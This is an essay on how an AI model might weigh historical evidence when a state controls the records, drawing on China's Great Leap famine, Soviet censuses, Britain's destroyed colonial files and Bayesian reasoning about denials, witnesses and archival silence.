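# How an AI should weigh evidence about history when a state controls the records

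## The question and the terms it needs

Governments make and keep many of the records historians use to work out what those governments did. Historians can usually manage this because archives open after some decades, officials write memoirs, and courts and newspapers leave their own accounts. For some of the worst episodes of the twentieth century, these correctives were weak or missing because the state accused of causing mass death also ran the press, the police, the census office and the archives. It chose what to write down, what to destroy and who could read the rest. A controlled record is evidence whose creation, survival or accessibility depends on a party with a stake in what it shows.

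People now ask AI language models about such events. These models are programs that learn from very large collections of text and reply in ordinary prose. Someone might ask whether tens of millions of people died in China's famine of 1958 to 1962, which occurred during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to collectivise farming and industrialise the country quickly. Published answers to that question differ a good deal.

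The Chinese Communist Party governed China then and still does. The party Central Committee's *Resolution on certain questions in the history of our party* (1981) attributes the "serious difficulties" of 1959 to 1961 mainly to the leadership's own errors, along with natural calamities and the Soviet government's cancellation of contracts. It refers to "serious losses to our country and people" but gives no death toll. The party adopted another resolution on its history forty years later, published in English by China Daily as *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2021). Its chapter on Mao's years in power covers the Great Leap in half a sentence, in a list of mistakes, and does not mention famine or deaths.

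Numbers appear elsewhere in the party's output, but it is hard to identify an official one. Yang Jisheng, a retired reporter for the state news agency Xinhua whose father starved to death in 1959, told The Hindu that the party's official history records a population fall of 10 million by 1960. The same article gives the party's count as around 16 million dead from "natural disasters". Yang told the Guardian that the most officials had ever admitted was 20 million (Branigan, 2013, *China's Great Famine*). Yet according to China Unofficial Archives' *Using official statistics to estimate the death toll of the Great Famine*, the authorities have never announced a toll. Some of these accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a fall in population is a different measure from a death toll, and officials can admit a figure without the party adopting it.

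Survivors know who died in their own house but rarely know national totals. In *State Repression and Selective Expression* (2025), the political scientist Viola Rothschild analysed 307 interviews with survivors, and only 25 interviewees named natural disasters as a cause of the famine. A woman in Yimen county, Yunnan province, remembered her father starving to death, and his three sisters and younger brother dying too. About 60 miles away in Shuangbai county, where the 1960 death rate was well under half of Yimen's, people recalled hard years in which they mostly found something to eat.

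Scholars also disagree about how many people died in the famine. Garnaut's *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine* lists estimates of 27 to 30 million from demographers in the 1980s, 36 million from Yang, and fewer than 2.5 million from Sun Jingxian, a mathematics professor whose work party journals promoted from 2013.

Nearly all of these answers depend on records that the party holds. It had the household registers, its investigators' reports and the minutes of its meetings, so nobody was better placed to know what happened. It also has the most reason to mislead, because, as Yang told Branigan, facing the causes of the famine might damage its claim to rule. Outsiders cannot inspect the records it withholds, so they cannot tell how much the released ones differ from the full set.

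Records that a state controls can contain strong evidence against that state. The demographers who studied the famine in China worked from censuses and death rates that China's own statisticians released. According to Times Higher Education's *Hidden hunger, shameful secrets*, the official death rates by themselves imply about 15 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected had there been no famine. Discarding everything the state handled would therefore discard much of the case for the famine along with the official excuses. But an AI also shouldn't accept the official account just because the state had the data. It has to judge which parts of the record to believe, and on which questions.

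### How historians question a source

Source criticism is the historian's practice of asking who made a source, when, for whom, why, and how it reached us. The German historian Leopold von Ranke did much to make it systematic in 1824, when he published a separate volume examining the earlier writers that historians of his period relied on. Careful historians apply it claim by claim, because a witness can be right about the deaths in a village and wrong about the year. For example, Branigan gives Yang's age when his father died as 18, while The Hindu gives it as 19. This discrepancy doesn't affect any claim about the famine, and it isn't a good reason to trust or distrust everything else in the two articles.

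The questions reveal both strengths and weaknesses in the interviews that Rothschild used. The interviews are testimony, a person's report of what he or she saw, heard or did. They come from the Memory Project of the documentary filmmaker Wu Wenguang, who sent young filmmakers to 246 villages across twenty provinces, according to Duke University's *Wu Wenguang* (2014). The filmmakers mostly recorded elders in their own home villages, in local dialect, which probably made people more candid. But half a century had passed, the filmmakers had learned documentary methods rather than social research, and the sample was not representative.

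The party was also still in power, and Rothschild found signs that this shaped what people were willing to say. Interviewees from counties with higher death rates described the period in darker language than others but did not criticise the state more openly. People who talked about the communal canteens were more likely to criticise the state outright. The canteens were many villagers' only source of food, but the party dismantled them in 1961 and has since disowned them, so they may be a safer subject. A historian who concluded that interviewees were content because they did not openly accuse the state would probably be misreading the transcripts.

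Provenance is the chain of custody of a document, from its making to its present reader. Much of the material in *Tombstone*, Yang's history of the famine, has an unusual provenance. Yang visited provincial archives with official letters of introduction, pretending to study farm policy, and was helped by local officials and Xinhua colleagues who knew his real purpose. In Guizhou, the archive staff sent him to their director, and the decision then passed to the province's deputy party secretary and on to the party secretary. When the party secretary proposed asking the central government, Yang made his excuses and left.

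Access has changed more than once since then. In *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* (International Herald Tribune, 2010), the historian Frank Dikötter described a "quiet revolution" in which archives were declassifying large numbers of files. By January 2013, Branigan reported, the historian Zhou Xun was writing that archives had already closed much of the material in her collection of famine documents. At the end of 2025, Rothschild described archival documents from the time as still hidden. When a file closes again, other scholars can no longer check a published transcription against the original, so they depend on the honesty and care of whoever copied it.

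Historians also separate primary sources, which participants or witnesses produced, from secondary sources, which later writers based on them. The same source can be either, depending on the question. Sun's articles are secondary sources on the famine and primary sources on the party's 2013 campaign to influence how people remember it. The newspaper profiles of Yang are good evidence of what he told reporters, but they add little to what he had already published about the death toll. Sources that agree are independent only if neither copied the other and they share no origin except the event itself. The profiles and Yang's own work both give his figure of 36 million, but they are not independent. Yang in turn had relied on estimates by other researchers. Even a hundred articles that give his figure might all repeat a single estimate.

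An internal record is one that officials made for use inside the state, such as minutes, an inspector's report or a police tally, while a public statement is for everyone else. Dikötter complained in 2010 that the party usually blamed the weather in public while its own archives held detailed records of the horror. Internal records are often franker because a government needs usable information to govern. But officials lie to their superiors too. In an interview Rothschild quotes, a village doctor in Shaanxi province recalled that when the village produced 500 jin of grain (a jin is half a kilogram), cadres reported 10,000 or even 20,000. Those internal reports were false because the people reading them rewarded large numbers. Secrecy alone is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, and it helps more to ask what the writer stood to gain from the intended reader.

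### Four questions that disputes run together

People arguing about events like the famine tend to mix up whether the event happened, how large it was, who ordered it, and what to call it. Each question needs different evidence, and an AI can answer one firmly and another tentatively.

There is little dispute left about whether the famine happened. Even Sun's figure, taken at face value, means that about as many people died as live in a large city. Sun disputes only the size of the death toll, yet he presented his argument as the exposure of a "massive rumour". His patron Li Shenming, then a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, went further and called the figure of thirty million a fabrication that hostile Western forces had spread to bring down socialism. Garnaut judges the result a success for the campaign because it introduced doubt about a sound body of research without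 the leadership having to take a public stand. Showing that an estimate of 45 million is too high would likewise not show that the famine was minor.

Judging who was responsible for the famine requires evidence of what people ordered and knew. Population figures can't provide it, and survivors can provide only some of it. Rothschild's interviewees talked mostly about the brigade leaders and team captains they dealt with every day, and very little about Beijing, so their testimony is strong evidence of what cadres did in a village but not of what Mao knew. To learn what he knew, historians need minutes and correspondence from the senior leadership. Branigan reports that research by Yang and others has shown that senior leaders knew of the famine as early as 1958.

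The name given to an event can also imply a view about blame. The party's phrases have included "three years of natural disasters" and "three years of difficulties", and both do this. "Famine" does too, if it suggests that food simply ran out. After inspecting work brigades in Neijiang, in Sichuan province, officials estimated that 80 per cent of those who died of hunger had been refused food as a punishment. If that was at all typical, "famine" is accurate but omits that many of the dead were deliberately denied food. Some names, such as "genocide", are also legal categories with their own tests. In 2018 a tribunal that Cambodia ran jointly with the United Nations convicted two surviving Khmer Rouge leaders of genocide, but only for crimes against minorities. Most of the regime's victims belonged to the Khmer majority, and the genocide convictions did not cover their deaths, though this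 does not change how many people died.

### Three cases

The Soviet Union under Joseph Stalin is the case in which the archives opened most fully. Stalin's government forced peasants into collective farms from 1929, and a famine in 1932 and 1933 killed millions. In the Great Terror of 1937 and 1938, the secret police shot hundreds of thousands of people and sent many more to the labour camps of the Gulag. Stalin died in 1953, and his successor Nikita Khrushchev denounced some of his crimes in a closed session of the 1956 party congress, but the police files stayed secret. For decades, foreign scholars relied on émigré memoirs, published statistics and guesswork. Selected researchers began to see the files in the late 1980s, and many more archives opened around the time of the Soviet collapse in 1991, though the security services kept control of many of their own files.

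In Cambodia, the first large release of documents came much sooner after the events. The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement under Pol Pot, captured the capital, Phnom Penh, on 17 April 1975, emptied the cities and shut out nearly all foreigners. While they ruled, the outside world learned what was happening largely from refugees who had reached Thailand or Vietnam. Vietnam invaded in December 1978 and took Phnom Penh on 7 January 1979, and its soldiers found thousands of pages of files at the prison known as S-21. Control of the files had passed from the accused to Vietnam, which had its own reasons for publicising what they contained.

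China has had no such break. The Great Leap began in 1958, food ran short by the end of that year, and by the middle of 1959 much of the country was starving. According to Garnaut, the prevailing view at a conference of 7,000 officials in January 1962 was that natural disasters were mainly to blame for serious agricultural problems and some deaths from malnutrition in isolated districts. The government began releasing death rates in 1979, and the first clear estimates of the famine's scale followed within a few years. *Tombstone* was published in Hong Kong in 2008, and the mainland authorities banned it. In 2013 the leadership told officials to combat "historical nihilism", its term for accounts of the past that undermine the party. Sun's articles began to appear in party journals that August.

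### How an AI's position differs from a historian's

A language model acquires what it can tell a user in three ways. In pretraining, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers to make it better at predicting what comes next in a large body of text. In post-training, the developer trains the model further, often on sample answers and ratings of its replies, which shapes how it answers and what it declines to discuss. In retrieval, the model looks up documents while answering, for example through a web search, and draws on what it finds. Text from a controlled record can enter at any of these points, and researchers have begun to audit models to see how much of it they repeat.

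A model cannot ask an archive for the next box, examine a stamp or notice that a catalogue skips file numbers. Yang learned something in Guizhou without reading a page, because officials referred a question about farm statistics to Beijing, which they would not usually do if the statistics were routine. A model cannot tell a file that nobody has published or described from one that never existed, because both are missing from the text it has.

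Pretraining also leaves a model with no list of sources, so ordinarily neither the model nor its user can tell which documents lie behind a given sentence, or whether a thousand repetitions come from one source. This matters more where a state decides what gets repeated. At a conference in Wuhan in July 2014, Yang pointed out that most people there knew Sun's argument from the internet, while few had read Yang's own banned book. Garnaut found the Chinese-language web by then "saturated" with attacks on the idea of a massive famine, so that a person searching it would find two rival views, one with thirty million dead and one with three million. A model trained on the same pages would be exposed to both, in proportions heavily influenced by editors and censors. Retrieval helps with tracing because the user can see which pages the model consulted, but a search engine can return only what someone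 has been free to post.

The model has some advantages over a human historian. It can compare accounts in Russian, Khmer and Chinese within minutes, and a state can't pressure it by threatening to revoke its visa.

A model also differs from a historian in its reach. It answers millions of people in many languages, and because the available text differs between languages, someone asking about the famine in Chinese may get a different answer from someone asking in English, and neither would know. Historians' errors are public. When Sun published a list of ten alleged mistakes in *Tombstone*, Yang replied in print, and anyone with access to both could judge. A model gives most of its answers privately, to one person at a time, so no one can compile a similar list of its mistakes.

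## How a state shapes the historical record

Before a historian can read an official document, or a language model can learn from it, someone has to write it, send it to a superior, store it, let outsiders see it, and copy or print it. Officials can distort the record at each step. A false harvest report misleads the government itself, while a closed archive misleads only outsiders. Historians try to work out at which step the distortion happened so they know where better evidence might survive.

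### Making a record and reporting it upward

Clerks fill in the boxes a form provides, so a category can mislead even when every entry in it is accurate, as some categories in Soviet police statistics did. Officials sometimes forge documents. But a record can become badly wrong without anyone at the top ordering a lie. The standard example is the Chinese harvest reports of 1958.

*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes the incentives. Mao spent early 1958 attacking senior colleagues who wanted slower growth. He promoted enthusiasts, and some cautious provincial leaders lost their posts. On 8 June a commune in Henan province announced a wheat yield of 2,015 jin per mu (a mu is about a fifteenth of a hectare). Three days later the record was 2,394, and by 22 September it was 8,585. People called these records "sputniks", after the Soviet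 satellite. Claims for rice were even larger. One from Guangdong province on 5 September reached 60,437 jin per mu, or about 450 tonnes per hectare, whereas Chinese rice fields today average about seven tonnes.

All 22 provinces that Fan and colleagues list overstated their 1958 grain output to the central government. Shandong reported about four times its real harvest and Sichuan twice. Jilin exaggerated least, by 13.4 per cent. Its strength was heavy industry, so its officials probably had less to gain from overstating grain output.

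Beijing had few ways to check the harvest reports. The government had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not signal a shortage. Newspapers printed the claims of record harvests, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw. Mao and his colleagues began to worry about what to do with the supposed surplus, and Mao proposed planting less. The area sown with grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. The harvest shrank that year, yet the state collected ten per cent more grain than the year before and raised its net exports to 4.16 million tons.

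Fan and colleagues tried to measure how much of this the central government believed by comparing two flows of grain between 1954 and 1966. The central government decided how much grain left each province, and provincial officials decided how much to sell back to hungry villages. By 1959, provincial officials were selling back more where the famine was worse. The central government began taking less grain from the worst-hit provinces only in 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine and the central government was largely unaware of it.

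That conclusion assumes that leaders who knew about the famine would have acted. Leaders who knew but cared more about exports and industry would have produced the same pattern, and Branigan's report that senior leaders knew as early as 1958 supports this explanation. The comparison is better evidence about the provincial officials, who were responding to a famine that their own reports concealed.

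Outsiders could tell early on that the harvest figures were wrong. The government first announced 375 million tons of grain for 1958, about double the previous year's 185 million, and then cut the figure to 250 million. *Communes and the Agricultural Crisis in China* (1962) put the harvest at 210 million tons. By that estimate, the correction removed most of the exaggeration, but the new figure was still about a fifth too high.

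### An unwelcome count

Leaders can also receive an accurate report and reject it. The Soviet Union held a census on 6 January 1937, its first in ten years. The internal report, translated into English as *1937*, gave a population of 162,003,225, including the army and the contingents of the NKVD, the secret police. It described the preparations as considerably better than those for the 1926 census and presented growth of about one per cent a year as a good result.

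Stalin's government had led people to expect far more. Projections from natural growth had pointed to 186.4 million, according to von Geldern in *The Lost Census*. The shortfall of about 24 million is not a death toll, because the projection may have been too high and famines also prevent births. But the government found it embarrassing enough to suppress the census and arrest many of the statisticians. *The Failure of Demographic Statistics* records that three successive heads of the central statistical office were executed between 1937 and 1939.

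Their successors held a new census in January 1939. *Censuses on the brink of the War* reports that the head of the office, Ivan Sautin, gave Stalin a preliminary total of 167.3 million on 10 February. A month later Stalin told a party congress that the country had 170 million people, and the official result was 170,557,093. Most specialists trusted the census until the archives opened. Researchers now know that the organisers had a secret procedure for distorting the results, though they disagree about how far the census as a whole can be trusted.

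In 1939 the American magazine Time reported that the suppression of the 1937 census figures, and the disappearance of the statisticians, had raised doubts abroad about Soviet strength. The magazine interpreted the new census as an attempt to reassure London and Paris during negotiations over a pact. So observers could guess that the hidden number was low, but they could not learn how low until the late 1980s.

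Even a recovered figure needs checking. Von Geldern gives the population increase since 1926 as 7.2 million, and the internal report gives 15 million. His numbers imply a total of about 156 million, so he may have used a count that left out the army and NKVD contingents.

### Keeping and destroying

Democracies also destroy and hide records. As Britain gave up its colonies, its officials sorted through the files before new governments took over, burning some and sinking others at sea. Surviving instructions from Kenya allowed staff to drop weighted crates into deep water without currents, as far from the coast as practicable. Imperial & Global Forum's *Destroying and Doctoring the Empire’s Past* (2025) adds that officials removed awkward papers from some folders and handed the folders over as if nothing had been removed. According to History Workshop, the guidelines were vague and told officials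 to avoid embarrassing Britain. The practice became known as Operation Legacy.

Officials shipped a further group of files to Britain. In 1963 Robert Turner, an official in North Borneo, wrote that his subordinate's reports were unsuitable for local ministers to see, and that he was sending them to London, where they might help some future Gibbon write the decline and fall of the British Empire. Dawn's *How the British empire hid its past*, which quotes the letter, reports that the Foreign Office kept such files for decades at Hanslope Park, a secure site in Buckinghamshire, although the law required it to release them after thirty years.

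Hardly anyone outside the government knew about the collection until 2011, when elderly Kenyans who were suing Britain over torture in colonial detention camps forced the Foreign Office to disclose it. Dawn reported that the collection held 8,800 files. An independent audit found more than 20,000, according to Carleton University, and nobody can say how many others officials destroyed.

Unlike Chinese famine survivors, the Kenyans had a court that could compel the government to answer. Even so, disclosure took about half a century, and the burned files could not be recovered. The surviving files are a skewed sample because officials tried, unevenly, to remove whatever looked worst. In Malaya, fairly junior staff decided what to burn, so a gap in the files there may reflect haste rather than a particular secret.

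### Opening and closing archives

A government that keeps its files can still decide who reads them. After the Soviet archives partly opened, Memorial, a Russian society founded in the late 1980s, did much of the work of finding and indexing the names of Stalin's victims. On 28 December 2021 Russia's Supreme Court ordered its liquidation, formally for failing to label its publications as the work of a "foreign agent". Memorial shared the Nobel Peace Prize the following year and now works from exile, as The Moscow Times' *‘Our Work Is About Every Human Life’* (2026) describes. The ruling left the state's files in place but removed the people inside Russia who knew them best and had spent decades making them usable.

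In November 2026, the Russian news site Verstka reported in *«Мерзкое время»* ("A vile time") that the authorities were closing museums about the Gulag while promoting the idea of a "genocide of the Soviet people", a phrase for Nazi crimes against Soviet civilians. A few weeks earlier, the website of a museum in a former NKVD prison in Tomsk had stopped working. The site held a database of almost 200,000 victims of Soviet repression, according to Andrei Filimonov in *Создание пустоты* ("Creating a void"). Researchers quoted in *How ‘Digital Oblivion’ Is Helping Russia Rewrite the Past* (Latour, 2026) warn that such losses help governments rewrite history.

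The best-known reversal in China happened at the Foreign Ministry's archive, which opened to historians in 2004, abruptly closed in 2012, and reopened only nominally in 2013, according to the Wilson Center's *China's Foreign Ministry Archive*. One historian told the South China Morning Post that about 8,000 of some 80,000 documents remained available, and that those were "basically useless". In the Asian Studies Association of Australia's *Navigating China's archives* (2016), a researcher who had finished work there in 2012 similarly estimated that around 90 per cent was blocked. Nobody outside the government knows the exact reason for the closure, but many scholars connect it with Xi Jinping's rise to power because other Chinese archives tightened their rules at about the same time.

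Officials chose which tenth of the collection stayed open, so a historian who finds nothing damaging in it has learned very little about the other nine tenths. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", and *Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies* (Messingschlager, 2026) applies the idea to Chinese sources generally. China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover more kinds of documents and data, and its revised secrets law of 2024 added a category of "work secrets". Researchers can't easily tell in advance which material these laws cover, so some avoid risky subjects. Public material can also disappear. Messingschlager cites one study of court decisions that vanished from an official database, and another that found only about 80 per cent of links to Chinese policy documents still worked after two years.

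Messingschlager advises historians to save copies, note when and how they obtained them, and state in print which material they could not access. Some historians of China also go to flea markets to buy files that offices have thrown away.

### Digitising

Readers may not notice that someone has edited a database, as they would if an archive turned them away. Glenn Tiffert, a historian of Chinese law, discovered such editing by accident. According to Graeme Smith of the Australian National University, Tiffert was about to throw out his paper copies of some 1950s journal articles, because his library subscribed to the digital versions, when he decided on a hunch to compare the two.

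In *Peering down the Memory Hole*, published in the *American Historical Review* in 2019, Tiffert compared the printed issues of *Political-Legal Research* and *Law Science*, China's two leading law journals of the 1950s, with their online editions. For 1956 to 1958, 63 articles were missing online. According to Rebecca Tushnet's review of the study for Jotwell, these made up more than 8 per cent of the articles and 11 per cent of the pages, and many were lead articles. History News Network's *China's Cover-Up* reports that the same 63 were missing from two separate services, the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, which has links to Tsinghua University, and the government-sponsored National Social Sciences Database.

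In these years the party invited criticism and then punished those who gave it. In the printed journals, some lawyers argue for judicial independence and the presumption of innocence, and others then denounce them. The online editions omit most of what the first group wrote, so someone relying on them would mainly read the attacks and might conclude that few Chinese lawyers ever supported these principles.

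Readers had almost no way to notice that articles were missing, because the online tables of contents left them out too. A careful reader could have spotted jumps in the page numbers on one service, but the other did not show page numbers. Few libraries outside China own a full printed run, and those that do often store the fragile volumes off site.

The comparison with print proves that the articles are gone, and the pattern of authors and topics makes careless scanning a very unlikely explanation. The evidence doesn't establish who ordered the removals. Tiffert could not determine when the articles vanished, only that both services had once carried them. Because the two lists match, a shared instruction seems likely. He also wrote an algorithm that identified the disfavoured articles with 95 per cent success, which shows that censors could automate the work but not that they have. Another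 journal, *Studies in Law*, was missing 87 per cent of its pages for 1978 and 1979, when China was rebuilding its legal system.

Most gaps online have more ordinary causes than censorship. Zaagsma's *Digital History and the Politics of Digitization* cites a 2017 survey in which European heritage institutions had digitised 22 per cent of their collections and catalogued 58 per cent. A document's absence from the web is therefore weak evidence of censorship by itself. Tiffert's case is much stronger because the gaps are in journals that the services presented as complete, and the missing material is mostly from one side of an argument.

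### Publishing

Editors make further cuts before a history goes to print. China's counties publish official local histories called gazetteers, whose drafts usually go through at least three rounds of internal review. *Making Local Histories* compares drafts with printed versions for four counties in Guangxi province, and finds that the printed versions contain altered data and tend to underreport events. Four counties are too few to show how common this is across China. The drafts may also be incomplete, since their editors knew that officials would review them.

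Foreign publishers can help a state restrict what people read. In 2017 Cambridge University Press blocked readers in China from 315 articles and reviews in *The China Quarterly* at the request of Chinese censors. It reversed the decision after protests. A state can also add to the published record, as when the party journals printed Sun's articles on the famine.

| Stage | Distortion | Trace it leaves | Check a historian can make |
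|---|---|---|---|
| Making | Forms and categories hide what happened | Odd or shifting definitions | Find the instructions for filling in the form |
| Reporting upward | Officials exaggerate success, or leaders suppress a bad result | Impossible yields, sudden revisions, a census with no published result | Compare reports with what officials did, and with earlier and later counts |
| Keeping | Staff burn, remove or hide files | Destruction orders, thin folders, gaps in numbering | Look for copies in other offices and countries, or seek disclosure in court |
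| Opening | Officials release a favourable selection | Shrinking catalogues, withdrawn files | Use copies and notes from earlier visits, and state what was closed |
| Digitising | Editors delete items from a collection that looks complete | Jumps in page numbers, if the service shows them | Compare with a printed copy |
| Publishing | Editors cut or alter the text before printing | Differences between drafts and the final version | Compare drafts, editions and translations |

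## How much a report proves when one party controls reporting

Knowing how officials can distort a record does not settle how far a particular report should change anyone's mind. One tool for that is the likelihood ratio: the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how to use it:

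posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds express how likely the claim seemed before the evidence, and posterior odds express how likely it seems afterwards. Odds of 3 to 1 in favour mean a 75 per cent chance. A likelihood ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. The probabilities in the worked examples are illustrative.

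Prior odds matter most for very strange claims. The French historians Langlois and Seignobos (1898), in *Introduction to the Study of History*, observed that thousands of people have declared they saw the devil, while no contemporary of Pisistratus, a ruler of ancient Athens, left a written record of having seen him. Historians still accept that Pisistratus existed and reject the devil, because the devil would conflict with all the established sciences. Mass killing by a government does not conflict with them, and governments have done it many times, so an accusation of it needs evidence, but not the kind a miracle would need.

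### Denials and admissions

Suppose a government accused of an atrocity would deny it with probability 0.98 if guilty and 1.0 if innocent. The likelihood ratio is 0.98, so someone who initially gave the accusation a 50 per cent chance of being true would lower that to about 49.5 per cent after hearing the denial. The denial proves almost nothing, even if the government repeats it many times.

Now suppose a guilty government would at some point admit the atrocity with probability 0.05, and an innocent one would falsely confess with probability 0.001. An admission is then 50 times as likely if the government is guilty, so it raises the same reader's probability of guilt from 50 per cent to 98. Such an admission is a statement against interest, a report that harms the party making it and is therefore less likely to be invented. Biblical scholars call a similar test the criterion of embarrassment.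 A confession is strong evidence even though guilty governments rarely confess, because innocent ones confess far more rarely.

The same reasoning applies to routine reports. E. Bruce Brooks notes that in official records, misses become hits and routs become victories. So an army's report of a victory has a likelihood ratio not far above 1, while its report of its own defeat deserves much more weight.

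The ratio of 50 would be much lower if a different government made the admission. A new regime that gains by blaming its predecessor might announce the crime with probability 0.9 if it happened and 0.3 if it did not. The ratio is then only 3, which takes a reader from even odds to 75 per cent. Vietnam had a motive of this sort when it publicised the Khmer Rouge's files. Khrushchev had a weaker one in 1956. He could blame Stalin, who was dead, but he had served under him and belonged to the same party. China's release of famine death rates, which began in 1979, is also a mixed case. Mao had died three years earlier and his successors were changing course, but the same party still ruled and its reputation suffered. In all these cases, the documents may be much stronger evidence than the announcement if outsiders can check them.

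A source's interest in making a claim can also change from one sentence to the next. In the party's 1981 resolution, the admission of the leadership's own errors deserves more weight than the claim that the weather and the Soviet government were to blame.

The numbers a government admits are useful mostly as a minimum. By Yang's account, the most that Chinese officials have conceded is 20 million famine deaths. A government trying to limit the damage to its reputation might admit that number whether the truth was 20 million or 36 million, so the admission barely helps anyone choose between those figures. But it does make a toll of 2.5 million very hard to believe.

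### Witnesses who agree

Suppose a witness would report a massacre with probability 0.4 if it happened and 0.1 if it did not, which gives the report a likelihood ratio of 4. If three witnesses report it independently, their ratios multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to more than 98 per cent. If all three are repeating one rumour, the combined ratio stays at 4, which raises the probability only to 80 per cent. Once the first has spoken, the other two would say the same thing whether or not the massacre happened, so each of their reports has a ratio of 1. Many real cases fall in between. If two refugees compared memories in a camp before anyone interviewed them, the second report might have a ratio of 2, for a combined ratio of 8.

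If a thousand newspapers print the same communiqué, an AI should count them as one report. If the state would have issued the communiqué whether or not it was true, even that one report has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change the AI's estimate. The Chinese newspapers that printed the record wheat yields of 1958, for example, added no evidence to the communes' own claims.

Langlois and Seignobos suggested ways to detect copying. Two people who watched the same event will notice different things, so accounts that give the same details in the same order probably have one origin. Agreement on a few points between accounts that otherwise differ is more convincing than perfect agreement. Separate observers may also share an interest, a vanity or a prejudice that leads them to the same error. Historians should therefore not assume that sources are independent without some reason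 to think so. This standard is hard to meet under a dictatorship, where everyone who writes inside the country works under the same censor.

The philosopher Aviezer Tucker has built a general account of historical knowledge on this kind of reasoning. According to a review of his book *Our Knowledge of the Past* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Tucker holds that historians start from present evidence and infer the common cause that produced it. They look for causal chains that preserve information. A letter kept in a drawer preserves it well, but a report that each level of officials rewrites may not. When several pieces of evidence agree, historians compare the explanation that they have a common cause with the explanation that each arose separately. A common cause is the better explanation if separate causes would hardly ever produce such agreement.

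When sources agree, the common cause need not be the event they describe. In 1958 the Chinese provinces agreed that the harvest was enormous. So many were very unlikely to have made the same mistake by chance, but they were all under pressure from above. Historians therefore have to trace reports back far enough to see whether their common origin is the event, a rumour or an instruction.

Tracing the chains is worthwhile because unreliable witnesses can together provide good evidence if they are independent. In *Historiographic Reasoning*, Tucker (2025) distinguishes passing on what one source knew from generating new knowledge out of several coherent and independent sources. Suppose a massacre took place in one of twenty villages, all equally likely, and that each witness names the right village half the time and otherwise picks one of the twenty at random. If one witness names a village,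 the chance that it is the right one is about 53 per cent. If a second, independent witness names the same village, the chance rises to about 96 per cent, because two people picking at random would seldom pick the same one.

This works only if the witnesses know something. *Convergence arguments in the philosophy of science* (2026) objects that people from entirely different backgrounds can agree and still lack knowledge. The arithmetic supports the objection, because witnesses who pick at random each have a ratio of 1, and the product of those ratios is still 1.

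Tucker does not think historians do these calculations. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he says they discard evidence that seems too unreliable and judge the rest by checking it against other evidence. Often they need only see that one explanation is vastly more probable than another. The reviewer accepts much of this but doubts that historical knowledge and interpretation can be separated as neatly as Tucker claims. That doubt matters more for deciding what to call an event than for deciding whether it happened.

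### Whether testimony deserves trust by default

Philosophers agree that people cannot do without testimony. Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that even David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish sceptic, thought no kind of reasoning was more common or more useful than reasoning from testimony. Philosophers disagree about when a listener is entitled to believe it.

A view that goes back to Hume holds that a listener needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, and C. A. J. Coady, a modern philosopher, held that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes objections to both views. Coady argued that nobody has time to check personally whether testimony about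 history or medicine is generally sound, and that checking one person's word usually means relying on someone else's. Critics reply that trust by default excuses gullibility, since a reader with no reason to doubt an anonymous blogger could believe whatever the blogger wrote.

Coady also argued that people could not communicate unless many of their beliefs were true, according to *Against Coady on Hume on Testimony*, which takes Hume's side. But his argument concerns testimony in general. Even if he is right, most of what people say to each other, about meals, relatives and the time of day, could be true while most of what they say in public about their government is false.

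The two views lead to nearly the same conclusion when a state reports on itself. Default trust ends when there is good reason for doubt, such as when a state controls the records and has a motive to mislead. The views differ more over an unknown villager who says her brother starved. Reid and Coady would count her account as evidence from the start. A follower of Hume would first look for grounds to believe her, such as evidence that she lived there and gained nothing by inventing the story. In practice, a historian would make those checks in either case, so the dispute matters most when checking is impossible.

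Historians had worked out such checks long before the modern debate. Tucker, in *Miracles, historical testimonies, and probabilities*, complains that both Hume and his critics ignored the methods that German biblical scholars began developing in the late eighteenth century. Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony* contrasts Coady's broad policy of trusting testimony with Steven Shapin's interest in how particular communities decide whom to believe. Shapin's question is closer to the historian's, especially in a place where people are punished for speaking honestly. There, a villager's praise of the government is much weaker evidence than the same villager's complaint.

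### When silence counts

Sometimes the only evidence against an event is that no source mentions it. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (2018) explains the philosopher Timothy McGrew's analysis of this argument from silence and applies it to early Christian writers. The analysis depends on three probabilities: that the writer noticed the event if it happened, that he recorded it if he noticed it, and that, if he recorded it, the record survived and historians know of it.

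Multiplying the three gives roughly the chance that historians would have a record if the event had happened. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of silence even if the event happened. If the event never happened, silence is nearly certain, so the likelihood ratio against the event is about 1 divided by the chance of silence if it did happen. The table starts from even odds. The first two rows use Milstead's numbers, and the third adds a closed archive.

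| Sources | Noticed | Recorded | Survived and known | Chance of silence if the event happened | Chance, after silence, that it did not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 79% |
| Middling | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 59% |
| Closed archive | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 50.4% |

Officials in the closed-archive case almost certainly noticed the event and wrote it down. Because outsiders cannot see what they wrote, failing to find a record barely changes the probability that the event happened. A government that keeps its files shut therefore gives no real evidence of innocence when it says that no document proves the accusation. If the same archive were fully open and nine in ten of its records had survived, finding no record would raise the probability that nothing happened to about 81 per cent.

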